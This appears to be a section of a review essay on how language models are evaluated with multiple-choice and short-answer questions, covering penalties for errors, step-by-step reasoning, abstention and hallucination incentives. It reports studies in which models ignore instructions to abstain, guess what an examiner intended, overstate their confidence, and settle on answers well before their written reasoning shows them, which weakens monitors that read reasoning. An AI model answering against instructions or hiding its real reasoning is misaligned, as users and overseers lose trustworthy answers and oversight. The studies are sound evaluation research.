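### Penalising wrong picks

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, gave models an explicit way to reject all the options. They took the ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro and excluded 47 with errors in the answer key and 72 for which another option could also be correct, which left 1,118. They then removed the correct option from each question, leaving nine. In the prompt, they told the models to abstain if no option was correct, and that a correct answer would score 4 points, a wrong one −1 and replying "ABSTAIN" 0. The models could reason before answering.

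A model might pick a wrong option because it can't solve the problem, so Kim and Jung also calculated the rate of wrong picks on only the questions the model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test.

| Model | Accuracy on the original test | Wrong picks, all questions | Wrong picks, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
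| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but Sonnet picks a wrong option about twice as often on questions it can reliably solve. The set of reliably solved questions differs for each model, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Qwen3-8B's low figure is less certain because only 77% of its replies were complete and readable. On a set of 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini had much higher rates, at 32.7% and 42.2%.

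The experiment lacks an important control, because Kim and Jung didn't let models abstain when the correct option was present. A model that abstained on every question would score perfectly in the last two columns, so a low rate of wrong picks could reflect either general caution or the ability to recognise that a list has no correct option.

Changing the penalty had little effect, but changing the instruction had a large one. This table gives the rates of wrong picks on reliably solved questions:

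| Model | Range over penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 | Scoring rule only | "Abstain if unsure" | "Abstain if none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.5–46.8% | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.6–27.8% | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8–13.2% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1–10.2% | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |

The penalties were small compared with the reward. With 4 points for a correct answer and a penalty of L for a wrong one, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds L/(4 + L), which is 11%, 20% and 33% for the three penalties. A model that considers an option 40% likely to be correct should therefore pick it under all three. The models ignored differences between mild penalties, but they might still respond to a severe one.

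### Picking the least wrong option

Whether these picks are errors depends on what information the model has about the test. In one of Kim and Jung's examples, GPT-5-mini calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, noted that the closest option was 1.618, and picked it. In another, it calculated the answer as 3, noted that 3 wasn't an option, and concluded that the question writer must have meant a similar problem whose answer is 6.

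In both cases the model solved the problem and recognised that its answer was missing. It then treated the question as a flawed exam item and guessed which answer the examiner wanted. Guessing this way is sensible on an ordinary test, where a blank earns nothing and some questions contain mistakes. Kim and Jung found answer-key errors in nearly 4% of the original questions. Under the scoring rule alone, guessing can be the best choice if the model thinks its pick is more than 20% likely to be the intended answer.

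The same applies to much of Góral and colleagues' test. A model that replies "A" after being told to pick an option no matter what has followed its instructions, and its reply is little evidence of what it believes. When the researchers replaced the numbers with random nouns, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked words such as "chair" as the answer to a sum. Góral and colleagues would still count this as a failure, because a useful assistant should object when a user's instructions are based on a mistake.

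The case for calling an answer an error is much stronger when the prompt says to abstain if no option is correct. In both of Kim and Jung's examples, GPT-5-mini was given this instruction and answered anyway. A person who asks a model to choose between several wrong answers needs to be told that they are all wrong, and a guess at what an examiner might have intended doesn't help.

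## Answering with and without step-by-step reasoning

Requiring a model to answer with only a letter tests what it can do without writing out its reasoning. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If the first token has to be the answer, the model can't write down an intermediate result and build on it, as it can when it reasons step by step.

Evaluators usually test models without step-by-step reasoning because the answers take fewer tokens. On Ukrainian legal exam items, Ovcharov found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 4 tokens when asked for a letter and 619 when told to reason. Some users also run models in a fast mode and need a score for that mode. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the company DeepSeek, lists separate scores for no reasoning, high effort and maximum effort. Safety researchers have another reason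 for these tests. Some hope to catch harmful behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but as Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Theater*, this is unreliable if a model can settle on an answer well before its text reveals one.

Some current models don't let users switch off reasoning. Ovcharov reports that GPT-5.6 on Amazon's Bedrock service rejects the setting that would do so. In other models, the setting reduces reasoning but doesn't eliminate it. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. With its thinking mode on, the model scored 63% and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens. With the mode off, it scored 24% but still wrote 4,062 tokens, far more than it takes to state a number. A published "non-thinking" score can therefore reflect a lot of written reasoning, unless the tester accepted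 only a bare answer.

### Where reasoning helped in 2024

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 published comparisons of answers with and without step-by-step reasoning from 110 papers. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The paper questioned the common belief that reasoning improves answers to almost any question that takes some thought.

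Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by little or nothing on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's reply.

To find out why, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The models wrote their plan as a short program. Then either the model stated the result at once, the model worked through the plan step by step, or a computer ran the program. Having a plan and stating the result at once brought less than half of the improvement on many datasets.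 Working through the plan brought much more, and running the program usually did best. Reasoning seems to have helped these models mainly by letting them work through the calculation.

This pattern varied little with answer format. Step-by-step reasoning brought no overall gain on MuSiQue, which asks for short written answers that combine several facts, and only a mild gain on a set of free-form tasks.

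### What reasoning models changed

The models in that study reasoned because they were prompted to. Reasoning models, which learn to reason in training, benefit from it even when they only have to recall a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning produced correct answers that the models could almost never reach without it. It proposes that the additional tokens give the model more computation regardless of their content, and that writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

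*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has stored from facts it hasn't. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but only 5–15% of the others. The gains were largest for rare facts and for questions that ask for a fact in reverse, such as giving the venue and asking for the band.

Reasoning can also lower a score. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% without reasoning and 81.9% with it. The paper suggests that reasoning makes the format of answers more variable on tasks the model can already do almost perfectly. If so, some of the lost points come from badly formatted replies rather than a loss of ability.

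| Model | Task | Change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +39 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Recalling rare facts | +20.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Recalling popular facts | +11.3 points |
| GPT-5 | Recalling facts in reverse | +19 points |
| GPT-5 | Recalling facts directly | +12 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Character-level tasks, one worked example | −8.0 points |

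The gains in recall seem to conflict with the results from 2024. Training probably explains much of the difference, but answer options may explain some of it. Many of Sprague and colleagues' tests outside mathematics were multiple choice, and an option that names the right fact can help the model recall it.

Letting a model reason for longer improves accuracy much less than letting it reason in the first place. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the length of reasoning in 14 models on three sets of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort, but its accuracy barely changed. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6% on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but did not improve further at 2,048.

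Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning can't add information about an arbitrary fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, beyond what the model already contains. This is compatible with the gains in recall, because a model can store many facts that it fails to give when it answers immediately.

### Reasoning before, after or without the options

Raman and colleagues both removed the options and varied when a model saw them. They tested systems ranging from 3-billion-parameter models to large commercial ones. Their benchmarks included exams such as MMLU, as well as mathematics, programming and economics questions that originally had no options. For the mathematics and programming questions, the wrong options came from other models' mistakes.

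| What the model sees | How it answers | Models tested this way |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | Reasons, then gives a letter | All |
| Question and options | Reasons, then gives a letter | All |
| Question only | Reasons, then writes its own answer | All |
| Question first, options later | Reasons about the question, then gives a bare letter | Non-reasoning models, and Qwen3 with reasoning off in the second step |
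| Question first, options later | Reasons about the question, then reasons again over the options | Reasoning models |

To compare formats, they removed questions that refer to the answer options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". For the free-form comparison, they kept only questions with answers that a program could grade.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they reasoned over the options than when they were given no options. The gap was even larger for reasoning models, nearly all of which scored above 90% with options. OpenAI's o3 was an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options and could gain at most 22.7 points.

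Some of this gap is lucky guessing. Raman and colleagues subtract that part and call the rest exploitation:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

A_MC is accuracy when the model reasons over k options, and A_FT is its accuracy on the same questions without options. For a model that scores 0.90 with four options and 0.60 without,

E = (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20

If this model guessed on the 40% of questions it can't answer in free form, it would get another 10% of all questions right and score 70%. It actually scores 90%, and the 0.20 is the difference, which guessing doesn't explain.

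E was positive for nearly every model and generally higher for reasoning models. The three reasoning models with the highest E had fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because E has a lower ceiling for more accurate models. With four options, E can't exceed 0.75 × (1 − A_FT), where A_FT is free-form accuracy. This limit is 30 points for a model with 60% free-form accuracy and 17 points for o3. A low E for a strong model is therefore weak evidence that it makes little use of the options.

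### Whether using the options is exploitation

Comparing candidate answers is a normal way to solve a problem, although the word "exploitation" suggests that the model has avoided solving it. Suppose a question asks which number satisfies x³ + x = 30 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5. A student who can't solve cubic equations can still substitute each number and find that 3 works. This takes some algebra, and an engineer choosing between four designs might work in much the same way.

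Partial knowledge also raises E. Suppose the model with 60% free-form accuracy can rule out two of the four options on every remaining question and guesses between the other two. It will score 80% with options, so E is 0.10 even though the options contain no accidental clues. E combines the effects of elimination, checking and clues like those Alex Turner found in TruthfulQA. All three make a multiple-choice score a poor predictor of free-form performance, which Raman and colleagues want to know. But if the user will supply the candidate answers, elimination and checking are among the skills the tester should measure.

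Strict grading of the free-form answers can also make E too large. The researchers' program compares numbers and algebraic expressions, and its published code has no step for accepting paraphrases. It also rejects answers that are more precise than the reference. If the reference is 2.9 and a model correctly calculates 2.88, the program marks the answer wrong, although the model could easily pick 2.9 from a list. With four options, E rises by 0.75 points for every percentage point of correct answers that the program rejects. If the program had wrongly rejected 10 percentage points of the answers in the worked example, correcting the grades would lower E from 0.20 to 0.125.

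Raman and colleagues checked how often a model picked the option closest to its own wrong answer. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they got right only when given options. Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, did it on 86% of such questions. Near misses therefore explain a minority of the gap for reasoning models, but this check doesn't cover correct answers that the program rejected because of their wording.

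The gaps in Raman and colleagues' study are also larger than those in studies that used language models to grade free-form answers. The 11 models Chen tested scored an average of 15 points lower on GPQA Diamond without options, before any correction for guessing. This is a good reason to treat the size of Raman and colleagues' gaps as less certain than their direction, though it doesn't prove that strict grading made them larger, since the questions and models also differ.

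### Options without the question, and "none of the above"

When the models saw only the options, even the weakest reasoning model scored higher than the strongest non-reasoning model. Qwen3 32B scored highest, at 13 points above chance. The clues in the options were strongest in benchmarks originally written as multiple choice. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense that normally has two options per question, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%.

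Adding more options and harder distractors didn't stop models from answering questions from the options alone. Raman and colleagues put MMLU and the ten-option MMLU-Pro on a common scale by correcting for guessing. MMLU-Pro was usually harder to answer from the options alone, but reasoning models did better on it than non-reasoning models did on MMLU. Two Mistral models also did better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU.

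The researchers then added a "none of the above" option. In four-option questions, it replaced the correct answer a quarter of the time and a random distractor otherwise. When the question was hidden, this change reduced reasoning models' lead from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, compared with 30% for non-reasoning models. In their written reasoning, they often treated the list as a trick question, to which "none of the above" is a common answer.

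Reasoning models also did worse with "none of the above" as an option when they could read the question. They reasoned about the question first and then again over the options, and most scored 2 to 15 points lower than when they reasoned over the ordinary options. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 was right 85% of the time when it chose "none of the above", but it chose it in only 58% of the cases where the correct answer was missing. In the other 42% it picked a wrong option, much like the models that Kim and Jung tested.

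### Reasoning first, then choosing

Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-form performance if the model does all its reasoning before it sees the options. A model that has no answer by then can still guess or recognise one among the options, but it can't test them one by one in writing.

To estimate what reasoning over the options adds, the researchers compared this set-up with ordinary multiple choice. They subtracted the model's option-only accuracy from its ordinary score and the chance level from its score when reasoning first, then subtracted the second result from the first. For example, if a model scores 90% on ordinary multiple choice, 35% from the options alone and 70% when reasoning first, and chance is 25%, the difference is (90 − 35) − (70 − 25) = 10 points. The difference was positive for all but one model, and larger for the Qwen3 models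 than for any non-reasoning model.

Balepur and colleagues showed that option-only accuracy partly reflects knowledge of the subject, so subtracting all of it probably makes this estimate too low. Models also sometimes solved a problem and then picked the wrong letter. The researchers' figure for this error ranged from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, so they counted a question as correct if either the free-form answer or the later letter was right. This makes a 10-point difference harder to produce by accident, but it also means the score for reasoning first cannot fall below the free-form score.

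The conclusion about a good proxy also rests on models that can answer with only a letter in the second step, which excludes most reasoning models. A tester could include them by having a separate program or model match the free-form answer to an option, although that is close to answer matching.

### Forcing an answer partway through

Boppana and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning at different points, asked it to answer immediately, and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. They tested the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on GPQA Diamond and a corrected version of MMLU. The options were visible from the start.

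They also predicted the final answer with a probe and a monitor. The probe, a small classifier, predicted the model's final letter from its internal activations up to that point. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't reveal one.

On MMLU, the forced answers and the probe predicted the eventual answer accurately from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies from R1, the probe's confidence in its prediction was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

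The researchers measured this by comparing how quickly forced answers and the monitor became more accurate. A difference near zero means they improved at about the same rate, as one would expect if the answer came from the written steps.

| Model | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU mainly requires recall, while GPQA Diamond requires several steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics and logic, where probes could decode the final answer only towards the end of the reasoning.

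Two MMLU questions show the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 went through the four options three times, but the probe had predicted B with over 90% confidence since the end of the prompt. The other question was what a print statement outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with confidence that rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's text mentioned the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A tester who asked for an answer letter immediately would probably have recorded the Python 2 answer.

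Whether an answer is settled early also depends on the model. In a version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need to work through several steps to answer questions that a large model can answer by recall.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when it continues after the answer is settled. The term may be too strong, since a person who is fairly sure of an answer may still check it, and the Python example shows that checking can change a confident answer. An early answer can also be wrong, because the probe predicts what the model will say, which may be incorrect. But for many questions the extra text made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its performance on MMLU with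 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its performance, with 50% fewer tokens.

### Two biases in opposite directions

Testing a model without step-by-step reasoning can underestimate its ability, especially in mathematics and on questions that take several steps. When the model is allowed to reason with the options visible, it can score higher than it would without them. The difference between its scores under the two protocols therefore combines a real gain from reasoning with help from the options.

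Suppose a model that can't see the options answers 40% of a set of four-option questions correctly without reasoning and 60% with it. If it sees the options but has to reply with only a letter, and guesses whenever it doesn't know, it will score 40 + 60/4 = 55%. If it can reason over the options, it might score 90%, as in the example above. Reasoning would then raise its multiple-choice score by 35 points but its free-form accuracy by only 20. The 55% is close to the model's free-form accuracy with reasoning only because lucky guesses add 15 points. With ten options, they would add 6, and the model would score 46%.

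Raman and colleagues recommend reporting reasoning and selection separately. For this model, a tester would report 60% for the answers it wrote after reasoning without the options and 90% for the letters it chose after reasoning with them.

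## Allowing the model to abstain

When a model has to answer every question, the tester can't tell which answers are guesses. Letting the model abstain can separate the guesses from the rest, but only if it declines the questions it would otherwise get wrong. Whether it does depends on its training and on the prompt's instructions about errors.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models invent facts partly because tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

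Plain accuracy scores declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. Because some guess always has a chance of being right, a model that maximises accuracy should never abstain. Even when asked for a stranger's birthday, it should name a date, since a blind guess is right about once in 365 times.

Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scoring also affects how models behave outside tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, "I don't know" may earn only 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some invented facts can earn 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that extra tests for invented facts will help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

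"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' false answers only partly to the way tests are scored. It also shows mathematically that a model trained to predict text will make some errors even if all of the text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training. Later training could correct this, but the paper argues that accuracy scores discourage developers from doing so.

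### Two models with similar accuracy

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short-answer factual questions. They ran the test once without mentioning the scoring and once with an instruction to always answer. The last column shows the share of answered questions that the model got right.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among given answers |
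|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |
| o4-mini, told to always answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |

When GPT-5-mini and o4-mini have to answer every question, their scores are less than two points apart. When they can decline, GPT-5-mini is right about twice as often as o4-mini on the questions it answers, but it answers a smaller share of all the questions correctly. Koriat and Goldsmith found a similar difference in the people they tested, which did not show up in forced scores.

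GPT-5-mini missed few right answers by declining to answer. When instructed to always answer, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 6 percentage points. Assuming its other answers were about as accurate in both runs, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the tester will score its answer, an approach they call an open rubric. The prompt can state either the penalty for an error or the equivalent credit for abstaining. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, and a misunderstanding of the scoring can't excuse a low score.

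They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce errors by having a model answer twice, check whether its answers agreed, and decline if they didn't. Without a stated rule, this check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9% of all questions but lowered its right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. It helped even when the penalty was zero, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of declining.

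Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree would probably work less well on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones. Two independent wrong guesses at an obscure date will rarely agree, but two random picks from four options agree a quarter of the time, and more often if the model tends to pick one letter.

Kalai and colleagues used thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The models responded to the stated rule, abstaining more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. They were still not cautious enough at 0.75 and 0.9, where all four scored below zero and would have scored zero by declining every question.

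### Whether models respond to larger penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to penalties. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, that a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, and set the penalty for an error at 1, 5, 25 or 100. They also ran the test without a penalty. The models could reason before answering.

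On GSM8K, where the models write their own answers, they almost never abstained at any penalty. The other two benchmarks were multiple choice, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the models never chose that option in about 70,000 replies, although they got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 25 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 6% wrong averages at most 0.94 − 25 × 0.06 = −0.56 points per question, so even the most accurate model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

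On GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions were harder for these models, some did abstain more when penalised. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on 4.9% of questions without a penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. Since GPT-4o used the "I don't know" option here, the option's complete absence from the MedQA answers is surprising, and it is worth checking that the scoring program recognised it there. If the count is right, the models may have been too sure of their medical answers.

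With a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident. No model got more than about three quarters of the answers right on this test, so GPT-4o still abstained far too rarely.

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that models often recognise their uncertainty and answer anyway. In one GSM8K example, Adrien earned $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and his salary then rose by 40%. The problem asks for their combined salary afterwards, but it is unclear how much Lylah's salary rose. DeepSeek V3's response mentioned the ambiguity, the penalty of 5 and the option of declining, then gave the answer 99,076.92. The researchers count this as wrong, but it is what the two would earn if Lylah's salary also rose by 40%, so the answer key may be at fault.

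*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced RiskEval, a test that uses penalties of up to 100 and asks models how confident they are. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the mixed-format Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

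These results are less favourable than Kalai and colleagues', and the prompts may explain part of the gap. Kalai and colleagues told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a given percentage, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues gave only the points, so a model had to work out the threshold. The models and questions also differed, so we can't assume the wording explains the whole gap without a direct comparison.

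### Confidence and the decision to abstain

A model can ignore a penalty and still decline the questions it is least sure about. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence on a ten-step scale before giving them the chance to abstain. The ratings predicted which questions each model would decline, as did a second confidence measure calibrated to match how often the models were right. The two measures were only weakly correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and together they predicted abstention better than either did alone.

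Moon also reports that, in this work, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. That was apparently too often, whereas the same model abstained too rarely under Mohamadi and colleagues' largest penalty. A model's confidence seems to influence which questions it declines, but the stated rule has much less control over how many it declines.

A tester could apply the threshold afterwards instead of relying on the model to decide when to abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did this by counting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. The table gives results for some of their models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and more. The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

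| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking mode | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The table supports only part of this. Every score improved, but none reached zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. Much of the improvement could therefore come from declining more questions, regardless of which ones. Stated confidence was also far too high on this benchmark, and for Gemini 3 Flash it differed from actual accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

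### How wording changes the abstention rate

Moon separated the effect of the stated threshold from the effect of telling the model how to abstain. The main experiments used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and short-answer questions from the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts stated only Kalai and colleagues' rule, and others added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

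| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Abstention should have risen with the threshold, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A tester who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that the models were abstaining because the threshold was strict.

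Other changes in wording also affected how often the models abstained. At the same threshold of 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two paraphrases. The rate was 55% when the prompt gave the models permission to abstain but no threshold. Kim and Jung's multiple-choice results showed a similar effect of wording.

Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other open models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the added line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. Individual decisions were also often inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, but without the added line, the 12 models did so on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that random variation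 could cause some of these reversals, and that the stated threshold might change how sure a model is.

To test whether the models could apply a threshold at all, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be right, and made them choose between giving it and abstaining. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the probability and the rule. Moon cites a multiple-choice study by Wu and colleagues in which models also made better decisions about risk when the decision was posed on its own.

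This evidence comes from a single-author preprint on small models, so it is weak evidence of how well frontier models follow a threshold. It better supports the claim that an abstention rate alone can't show that a model is following one.

Free text also makes abstentions harder to count. In a multiple-choice test, the letter for "I don't know" is unambiguous, but a written reply may express doubt and discuss the topic without ever giving an answer. Without the added line, 12.7% of the replies in Moon's study declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions although they had no such declaration. For one reasoning model, the grading model counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for a declaration counted 1%.

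### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question has no answer or leaves out necessary information. Kalai and colleagues describe a multiple-choice example from BBQ, a test of social bias. A Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that there is no way to know. Without that option, either answer would look like prejudice.

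Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench in 2025 to test whether models abstain when they should. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, it has 20 datasets of unanswerable or underspecified questions and scores models by precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate, recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained, and F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If half of 100 questions are answerable, a model that abstains on all 100 has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A model can therefore get a respectable F1 without answering any questions.

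Mohamadi and colleagues cite AbstentionBench and other work as evidence that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models worse at abstaining. The models often give a definite answer even when their written reasoning expresses doubt. This training usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as an accuracy score does.

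This effect isn't inevitable. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declined to answer nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions without being told to. But those questions have answers, and a model that declines when it can't recall an answer may still try to answer a question that makes no sense.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues also changed the reward. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty for an error. The prompt stated the penalty in use. On validation problems, where the model wrote its own answers, the results were:

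| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Even the mildest penalty almost halved the errors, while reducing right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced right answers by 19 percentage points and errors by only 2.5. This is still worthwhile if an error really loses 10 points. Under that scoring, the model trained without a penalty averages −0.26 per question and the one trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.35.

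These results make it unlikely that small models lack the information they need to abstain sensibly, but each row describes a separately trained model. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it abstained more at higher penalties, but the effect was weak. Moon had a similar problem with a 7-billion-parameter model trained at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen in training. Adding a request for a short reply raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%.

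### Rankings when errors cost points

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers in their main score. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, treats a wrong answer as worse than abstaining because this better reflects how useful a model is in practice. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, with an index from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the index as much as a right answer raises it, so a model with equal numbers of each scores 0, as does one that declines every question. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, which is only slightly better than the score of a model that never answers.

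Penalising errors can change how models rank, as it did for the four models in Kalai and colleagues' case study. The first two columns give accuracy, and the last two give the average score with 1 point deducted per error.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to always answer | Penalised score, no rule stated | Penalised score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
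| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

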